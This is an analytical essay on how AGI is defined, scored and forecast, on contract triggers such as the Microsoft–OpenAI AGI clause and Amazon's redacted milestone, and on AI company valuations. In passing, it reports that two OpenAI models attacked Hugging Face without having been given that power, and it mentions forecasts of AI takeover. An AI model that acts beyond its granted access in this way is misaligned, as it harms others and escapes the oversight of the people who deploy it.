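The survey is still good evidence about the effect of wording, but its forecasts are badly out of date. Respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported using one model to generate the proof and another to formalise and verify it. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and "superforecasters", who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had predicted even slower progress,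 while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, but they define it differently. In November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "Minimal AGI" matches Legg's older definition, which is based on what people can typically do. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested an "Einstein test", in which a developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

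These forecasts may not conflict. Almost no one could pass the Einstein test, so a system could easily be AGI by Legg's definition well before it was AGI by Hassabis's. If Google DeepMind promised to take some precaution when AGI arrived, it might have to take it a year or two earlier under one founder's definition than under the other's.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the term AGI and predicts when AI could replace particular workers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say an AI company has an "Automated Coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's higher bar is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company has, roughly, when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

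In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The group has also moved its dates later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, which suggests that the forecasters are at least trying to follow the evidence.

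Their milestone is clearer than AGI about what matters, but an outsider still couldn't observe it directly. It depends on whether a company would rather keep all of its human staff or all of its AI, and no company will have to make that choice.

Different definitions don't explain every disagreement. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a commercially available AI system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually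 all tasks before 2028. That milestone requires more ability, yet they expect it decades sooner. The conditions on cost and commercial sale can hardly account for such a gap, so the two groups must disagree about how fast AI is improving.

Results so far suggest the panel was too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

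The panel's question was also unusual because it asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which depends partly on how willing the panellists are to change their minds. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already corrected its report on a similar question. It first reported the answer as an ordinary probability, then as the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose a given scenario.

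The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is at the other extreme. Its last prediction for the coming year is just "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it without a definition. Benaich counted a prediction from the previous year as correct only if all its conditions held, and marked two of the ten right, five partly right and three wrong. The AGI prediction is the only one with no conditions he could check in this way.

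Other forecasters predict the consequences directly. Mowshowitz's (2026) round-up, *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. One section is headed "Time Until What?", which is a good question to ask about any AGI forecast.

### Turning AGI into a score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, is the most ambitious attempt to answer that question with a number. It adapts Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, assigns ten points to each, and counts a system that scores all 100 as AGI. Two OpenAI models scored as follows.

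| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, because it couldn't keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such a profile "jagged".

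"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but psychological theory doesn't require this, and other weights would give GPT-5 a total quite different from its 57 out of 100. An employer who mostly cares about knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning might give those four abilities 80% of the weight. GPT-5 scored 36 of 40 points on them, or 90%, and 21 of 60 on the other six, or 35%, so its total would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 35 = 79. Someone who considers memory essential to a mind might instead give 60% of the weight to the three kinds of memory. GPT-5 scored 8 of 30 points there and 49 of 70 elsewhere, so its total would be 44.

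| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27 | 57 |
| 80% on knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning | 39 | 79 |
| 60% on the three kinds of memory | 24 | 44 |

So the same test results could support a claim that GPT-5 was nearly four-fifths of the way to AGI or less than halfway there. With a contract threshold of 75 points, GPT-5 would pass or fail depending only on the choice of weights.

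However, the weights don't affect what counts as AGI under the paper's own rule. As long as every ability has some weight, a system can score 100 only by getting full marks in all ten. This partly answers *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), which objects that a system can earn nine points for speed even if it can't remember anything. That system still wouldn't count as AGI, but the objection does apply to partial scores, which people are likely to read as distances from AGI. A percentage suggests steady progress, but the last few points might take a month or a decade.

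*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average of the ten scores with a measure of how balanced the abilities are. A strict version would multiply the scores instead of adding them, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero.

The list of abilities matters more than the weights, because it can change the verdict. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score, on the grounds that human thought depends heavily on having a body. Averaging a zero for sensorimotor ability into Hendrycks's scores would lower GPT-5 from 57 to about 29, and a system with full marks from 100 to 50.

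The scoring still has an advantage over a chief executive's opinion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten abilities come from existing theory, so nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing which tests a system passes. But it finds that the definition doesn't say whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. Psychologists also grouped the abilities by how human scores vary together, so the same groups may not suit machines.

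The paper also bears on the prediction that specifying a vague term splits its supporters. Its authors include the campaigner Max Tegmark, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models. They have wanted very different things from AI policy, but they agreed on a definition. However, they chose to join the project, and none of them stood to gain or lose a right when a model reached a score of 100, so their agreement is only weak evidence against the prediction.

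### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

After Brockman's remarks about Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, so it assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades.

People have proposed many tests of machine intelligence. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to hold a conversation like a person. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied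 tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Astra's results didn't settle whether it is AGI. AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities. The available results varied widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

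The most instructive results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by itself. The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% when the testers used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

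Either number is defensible. The standard setup makes companies easier to compare. The adapted setup is arguably a fairer comparison with people, because a person playing the game would remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and Burnell and colleagues would want to test the system together with the software around it. Anyone writing a threshold of, say, 90% into a policy would have to specify the setup as well as the benchmark. Even then, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

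The answer also depends on which system gets the credit. A stronger internal OpenAI model generated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it, so the society was right not to count the proof as Astra's own work. But if the Charter's definition covers several systems together, OpenAI could perhaps count both.

### The case against a single threshold

Some critics think a better test wouldn't help, because there is no threshold worth finding. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They argue that AGI's arrival will be neither obvious nor immediately transformative. Companies and workers will need decades to adapt to a powerful system, as they did with electricity, so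 its release alone will change little.

They sort definitions of AGI by what each one describes, and find a fatal flaw in every kind. If AGI means an effect on the economy, as in OpenAI's Charter, we can't test for it in a laboratory, because the effect depends on how people use the system. If it means a humanlike way of thinking, we can't observe it reliably. If it means good performance on benchmarks, developers can train for the benchmarks without making anything useful. They conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of AGI should not change business plans, policy or safety measures.

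This argument is persuasive about the economy but weaker about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They argue that people can control a very capable system by limiting its power. But the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone giving them that power, which suggests that capability can sometimes turn into power. The attack shows that control gets harder as models improve, though not that it is impossible.

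Their most important concession was that they might be wrong to doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, and they called for early warning systems. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture the danger of self-improving AI, because a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself much, or could improve itself a lot without being AGI. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress makes the concession look more important than it did in 2025. It also supports their point about definitions, because the AI Futures Project's milestones track this danger much more closely than definitions of AGI do.

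Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal. They argue that when a goal is underspecified, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it, and no result counts against it. They also describe a "generality debt", which developers build up when they promise a system that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for and which kinds of generality are worth having. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve the people the technology will affect.

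Salvaggio, one of the paper's co-authors, applies the argument to government in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). He discusses an interview in which Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein used at least five descriptions of AGI. These ranged from doing anything a person can do behind a computer, only better, to exceeding people "in some cases". A policy designed for one of these could be useless for another. Salvaggio also cites a survey in which 76% of 475 researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That result has held up less well than the argument about definitions, and, as is usual in such surveys, the respondents may have meant different things by AGI.

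One could answer these objections by defining AGI better, as Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a definition that avoids their objections, but they think the word has too many cultural associations for any definition to control, and that pursuing a single grand goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones. If the field must have a shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, but they argue that researchers already have good ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients.

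A promise of caution needs a trigger, and neither essay gives a reason to do without one. Their arguments count against basing that trigger on overall ability. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, made a similar point in February 2026, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He said that because AI's abilities are so uneven, AGI may not arrive as a single breakthrough, and some systems may already have dangerous capabilities while remaining weak in other ways. A developer that took precautions only once its model scored 100 points could go through the entire dangerous period without them because the model still had a poor memory.

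## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause and Amazon's redacted milestone

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights if OpenAI reached AGI. The companies rewrote this AGI clause in 2023 and 2025 and seem to have removed it in April 2026, without ever using it. Both companies had lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and the full text of the contract, unlike most people who rely on a promise about AGI.

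### 2019: a licence that stopped short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent its computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of money for computing but that building a product would change its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which left AGI itself outside the deal.

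OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. The 36-page contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit, used a different definition. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's wording with "systems" changed to "a system". The singular makes it harder to argue that many specialised programs together count as AGI, but it does not clarify "most" or "outperform".

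OpenAI later said on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore make a declaration that it stood to gain from. Microsoft gained from delay, because it could keep selling OpenAI's newest models until the board declared AGI.

Those terms look risky for Microsoft, but at least some of its executives had doubted that AGI was close. In an early 2018 email that GeekWire found among documents from the Musk lawsuit, Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI a year earlier and seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected most of the money to come from Azure rather than from the investment. Microsoft had also supplied 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over mergers, restructuring and other major decisions, and that veto proved more valuable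 than anything in the AGI clause.

### 2023: a test worth about $100 billion

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and an agreement from that year set a new test for AGI. The test became public only in December 2024, in a press report on documents OpenAI had given investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the profit test supplemented the Charter's definition.

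This definition is an odd test of intelligence, but it was a reasonable way to protect investors. At the time, OpenAI's investors could earn only up to a fixed maximum. If OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until its technology could earn enough to pay them that maximum, it couldn't use a declaration to avoid paying. But the test could count systems that aren't AGI and miss ones that are. A company might earn $100 billion from a very good coding assistant that could do little else, while a true AGI might earn much less if competitors sold one too.

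The figure was also less exact than it looks, because the test was the "ability to generate" profits, not profits already earned. Someone would have had to make a forecast, and it isn't clear from the published accounts who. The threshold may also have been rising. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. From 2025 the target would grow by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. Four 20% increases would bring it to about $191 billion. If the AGI test was tied to what investors were owed, as the reported wording suggests, the threshold for AGI would have more than doubled in four years for reasons unrelated to AI.

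Microsoft still gained from delay, and OpenAI now had much less power to end it. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The Decoder also cites a source as saying that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, the clause had lost most of its force before anyone outside the two companies knew about the profit test.

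### October 2025: a panel of experts

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. According to GeekWire, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that his company's approval rights covered the conversion, which meant Microsoft could veto it. The companies agreed on the conversion and a new version of the AGI clause together.

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) set out new terms under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The companies also split Microsoft's rights into several parts, only some of which depended on AGI.

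| Right or duty | Without AGI | Once AGI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Ran through 2032 | Still ran through 2032, and included models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Ran through 2030 | Ended when the panel verified AGI |
| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Continued, with no end date given | Ended when the panel verified AGI |
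| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for outside developers | Continued | Ended |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Subject to compute thresholds | Thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI |

Microsoft could no longer lose its rights to the models themselves, because "research methods" didn't include a model's architecture, its weights (the internal numbers set by training) or the code that runs it. Microsoft still gained from later verification, because it would receive revenue and keep its exclusive position for longer. OpenAI gained from early verification, but it could no longer decide alone that AGI had been reached.

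The companies gave the decision to an expert panel but published neither the definition of AGI it would use nor how they would choose its members. The compute thresholds were the only part of the arrangement that an accountant could have checked. As far as the announcement shows, only OpenAI could start the panel's review, so Microsoft couldn't have asked for a ruling even when an early one would have helped it, for instance by freeing it from those thresholds.

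### 2026: from "unchanged" to a fixed date

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a very large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained "the same". The companies wanted to make clear that Amazon's investment hadn't altered Microsoft's rights, and they confirmed that a definition existed without disclosing it.

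Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI announced another amendment. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

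The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes its phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applies, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The phrase covers only the payments, and the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods. But Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, so it is unlikely that any part of the clause survived or that a later amendment had restored it by then.

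Suppose, for illustration, that the revenue share is worth $5 billion a year from the start of 2027. Under the October terms, Microsoft would receive $5 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, but $50 billion if verification took until the end of 2036. Under the April terms, Microsoft receives $20 billion by the end of 2030 in either case, or less if the cap applies. OpenAI gave up the chance that early verification would end its payments, while Microsoft gave up the chance to keep collecting long after 2030. Neither company now gains or loses anything from a claim that AGI has arrived.

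The companies had other reasons for the deal. An analyst quoted by Foley thought it might ease regulators' concerns about Microsoft locking customers in, and another thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI.

### Brockman's remark under each version

Brockman's remark in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI had no contractual effect. It would have had none under the October 2025 terms either, because OpenAI made no formal declaration. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI that month, the consequences would have depended on which version of the contract was in force.

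| Version in force | What OpenAI would have needed | What Microsoft would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A decision by its own board | Its rights to Astra and later models |
| 2023 | A case that its systems could earn investors about $100 billion | Probably nothing before 2030 |
| October 2025, confirmed in February 2026 | A formal declaration and the panel's agreement | Its revenue share, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods, but not Astra |
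| April 2026 | Nothing, because AGI no longer mattered | Nothing |

The 2019 version of the clause would have caused the worst dispute. OpenAI's board could have cited Astra's mathematics scores, and Microsoft could have cited Astra's much weaker results on computer tasks. Microsoft might also have argued that the board had a financial motive. The companies might have disagreed, too, about which rights a declaration of AGI would end. OpenAI's announcement suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to older, "pre-AGI" models, whereas Willison describes the clause as cancelling all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

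In 2023 the argument would have been about sales forecasts. OpenAI could hardly have shown that Astra was capable of earning $100 billion for investors while it was still losing money, although it could have tried, because the definition referred only to the "ability" to earn that much.

The panel would have faced the hardest question because Astra's results were uneven. Unless it had a numerical standard to score the model against, the panel would have had to choose its own tests and comparison group, working only from the Charter's sentence. In a close case, those choices would have determined whether Microsoft kept receiving billions of dollars.

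### Why careful companies sign vague terms

Legal scholars have good explanations for why well-advised companies would write a term as vague as the 2019 clause. The usual one is that a vague term takes less effort to negotiate than a precise one, though it may lead to an expensive dispute later. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, point out that if a term will matter only in some unlikely event, the parties should weight the cost of a dispute by the small chance that it ever happens.

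Suppose a precise definition of AGI would have cost $5 million in lawyers' and engineers' time, and a dispute over a vague one would cost $50 million. If the parties see a 2% chance of a dispute, the vague definition costs them $1 million on average and is the better choice. At 50%, the average cost is $25 million, and they should pay for the precise one. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits the order of events fairly well. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, the companies borrowed a sentence from the Charter, and they spent more effort on the clause as the models improved.

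Choi and Triantis also argue that the cost of going to court can improve a contract. They study company takeovers, in which the buyer can usually walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change". Lawyers could replace this phrase with something easy to check, such as a 20% fall in revenue, but revenue can fall for harmless reasons or hold up while a business is collapsing. With the vague phrase, a seller who thinks the buyer had no good reason to leave must pay for a lawsuit to prove it. Courts make mistakes, but their judgments tend to be right, so a seller with a strong case is more likely to think a lawsuit worth the money, and the expense discourages weak claims. This works only if the cost of a lawsuit is neither trivial nor overwhelming compared with the amount at stake.

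The $100 billion test is the kind of simple measure that Choi and Triantis warn about, easy to state but only loosely related to what the parties care about. Their defence of vague terms doesn't fit the 2019 definition very well, though. It would have required courts to be right reasonably often about whether something was AGI, which specialists disagree about. Legal fees would also have been too small next to the value of OpenAI's models to discourage anyone from suing.

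However, Choi and Triantis also count indirect costs, such as damage to a company's reputation. For OpenAI, the largest was probably being in a lawsuit with the company that ran its computers. That would have been a strong reason not to declare AGI on thin evidence in 2019, but it was weaker by 2026, when OpenAI also had cloud deals with Google and Amazon.

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) suggests that parties can save money by agreeing in advance on burdens and standards of proof and relying more on vague terms. The expert panel looks like a version of this approach. But the October announcement didn't specify whether the panel had to be sure that OpenAI had reached AGI or only had to think it more likely than not. With a system like Astra, that difference could easily have decided the outcome.

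Vagueness can also help one party at the other's expense, though these explanations treat it as helping both. *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023) gives lawyers a list of questions, and a yes to either of the first two is a reason to stay vague. The first is whether a vague term would give their own side a strategic advantage, and the second is whether a precise one would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal.

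In 2019 each company could plausibly have accepted a vague definition of AGI. OpenAI's board would get to interpret it. Asking for a low bar would have suggested that OpenAI planned to cut Microsoft off soon, and asking for a very high one would have suggested that it doubted its own mission. Microsoft could accept almost any wording if it thought AGI was decades away. The two sides could therefore sign without agreeing about the future, as we would expect from theories of vague promises.

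### Why the clause disappeared

The companies replaced a vague trigger before either of them used it, which fits the prediction that parties will renegotiate a duty tied to AGI before it binds them. Every known revision also reduced what Microsoft could lose, which fits the prediction too. In 2019 Microsoft could lose the models. By October 2025 it could lose only its revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods, and after April 2026 it seems to have had nothing at risk.

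But this is a single contract, and each revision was part of a larger bargain. OpenAI wanted money in 2023, permission to change its structure in 2025 and freedom to use other clouds in 2026, so Microsoft could ask for something in return each time. It may have asked for changes to the AGI clause because the wording was vague, or because the clause threatened its investment. A clear trigger would have threatened the investment just as much, and perhaps more, because it would have been harder to dispute.

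Making the trigger more precise didn't save it. The companies had a numerical trigger in 2023 but replaced it with a panel two years later, and they eventually settled on two dates, 2030 and 2032, and a cap. A date is easy to verify but has no connection with what AI can do. Dates suit a company that wants to know how much it will be paid, but they would be much less useful in a safety promise, where the point is to act when the technology becomes dangerous.

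The clause may once have had a public purpose. OpenAI's website presented the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence, alongside the nonprofit's control of the company, as part of a structure meant to keep AGI working for humanity. Since October 2025 Microsoft has had rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the announcement doesn't define "appropriate". Microsoft had a strong reason to remove the exclusion and a veto to bargain with. If the clause was a safeguard, the companies traded it away without consulting the people it might have protected. Those people may not have lost much, because a board that depended on Microsoft's computers might never have dared to use the clause.

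### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows how little outsiders can learn about a trigger even when the law requires a company to disclose the deal. On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion due on 31 March. Under the terms in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Amazon could invest the other $35 billion at any time, but had to do so once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The obligation would lapse if Amazon hadn't invested the full amount by the end of 2028.

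Amazon attached the agreement itself, a letter that covers the mechanics in detail. Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI had to tell Amazon about a "Mandatory Funding Event" within two business days, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon replaced the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event with three asterisks in square brackets. It also redacted the meaning of a "Specified Event" that could hold up the payment, and the conditions relating to the companies' other commercial agreements.

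#### Was the milestone AGI?

The claim that the milestone was AGI comes from the press. Two days before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion "could hinge" on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and said the terms were still under negotiation. Reuters repeated the story but couldn't immediately verify it, as Sharma noted in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. The report was right about the public listing and the split between $15 billion and $35 billion, which makes the part about AGI more credible. But the negotiators could have changed that part in the two days before signing.

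Amazon neither confirms nor denies it in its filing. In its press release, Amazon said only that the money would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

Altman seemed to deny this on the day of the announcement, but what he said could be true even if the milestone was AGI. He told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. He was describing a clause like Microsoft's, in which AGI ends something. In the deal that The Information described, reaching AGI would instead have triggered a $35 billion payment.

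The letter's two-day deadline for OpenAI makes sense only if the milestone was an event that happens on a particular day, such as signing a contract or reaching a sales figure or benchmark score. AGI would also qualify if the parties had agreed on a formal way of declaring it, but "AI that matches people at most tasks" would not. If AGI was the milestone, its definition must have been much more practical than any OpenAI has published.

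#### The money arrived anyway

In a filing on 31 July 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had invested $13.7 billion in OpenAI in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon didn't say why it had made the payments. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering in June, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, but the letter would have required Amazon to pay only after OpenAI had given it formal notice and publicly filed its registration statement.

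The Financial Times reported on 1 August that OpenAI had met neither condition and that Amazon had chosen to pay early. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (张), which relays the report in Chinese, describes the redacted milestone as a major breakthrough in AI technology. People familiar with the matter said Amazon committed the full amount after the April amendment ended Microsoft's near-exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud business. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal.

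The payments support this account. The milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it bought them in at least two portions in different quarters. Only its option to buy early let it choose "all or any portion" of the shares. This isn't proof, because the letter also allows a partial purchase if regulators have approved only some of the shares. Still, a voluntary payment is the simplest explanation.

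If so, Amazon's milestone was replaced, like Microsoft's clause, before anyone had to decide whether OpenAI had reached it. The redacted milestone doesn't seem to have determined when Amazon invested. Amazon had good reason not to wait, because it could buy at February's price and would have to buy anyway if OpenAI went public, which OpenAI was already preparing to do.

#### What the redactions hide

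The secrecy makes it hard to judge how vague these terms were. For almost two years after the 2023 agreement, the public could read only the Charter's definition of AGI, while OpenAI's investors had documents that mentioned $100 billion. The October 2025 contract may contain a careful definition with tests and percentages, or it may repeat the sentence from 2019. Companies that speak loosely about AGI in public may still have defined it fairly exactly in their private contracts.

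Some of the secrecy is ordinary, because a company that reveals its milestones helps its competitors and weakens its position in the next negotiation. Amazon left out parts of the letter, saying the information "is not material" and is of a type it treats as confidential. Investors in a company worth $2.8 trillion may not need to know what would trigger a $35 billion payment. But securities rules don't exist to inform people who want to know whether a powerful AI developer has a financial incentive to declare AGI. Only the parties may enforce Amazon's letter. The 2019 definition became public only because Musk took OpenAI to court, and by then the clause that used it no longer existed.

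## Funding and market data: whether investors pay for AGI

Amazon redacted its milestone, but AI companies' valuations are mostly public. In November 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. It is much harder to tell how much of each valuation reflects the prospect of AGI and how much reflects a business that was already growing very fast.

### Valuations and revenue

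OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June, according to the Associated Press. By October it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). In early November it reportedly raised only $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year in September, and it expected $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*).

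Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

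| Company and date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November, on September's revenue | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| OpenAI, November, on revenue expected by year-end | $1.25 trillion | $70 billion | 18 |
| Anthropic, offer price | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, end of first day | about $1.75 trillion | $67 billion | 26 |

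These are high multiples. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth more than Walmart, which sells roughly ten times as much. Investors paid similar multiples for both labs, although OpenAI's president had just welcomed everyone to the AGI era and Anthropic's chief executive avoids the term. If using the term added much to a company's price, we might expect a larger gap in OpenAI's favour. But two companies are a tiny sample, and they differ in many other ways.

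Share prices are also noisy. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), a loss of about $260 billion in the company's value. Investors' expectations about AGI probably didn't change that much in a few hours.

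### A bet on AGI or ordinary growth

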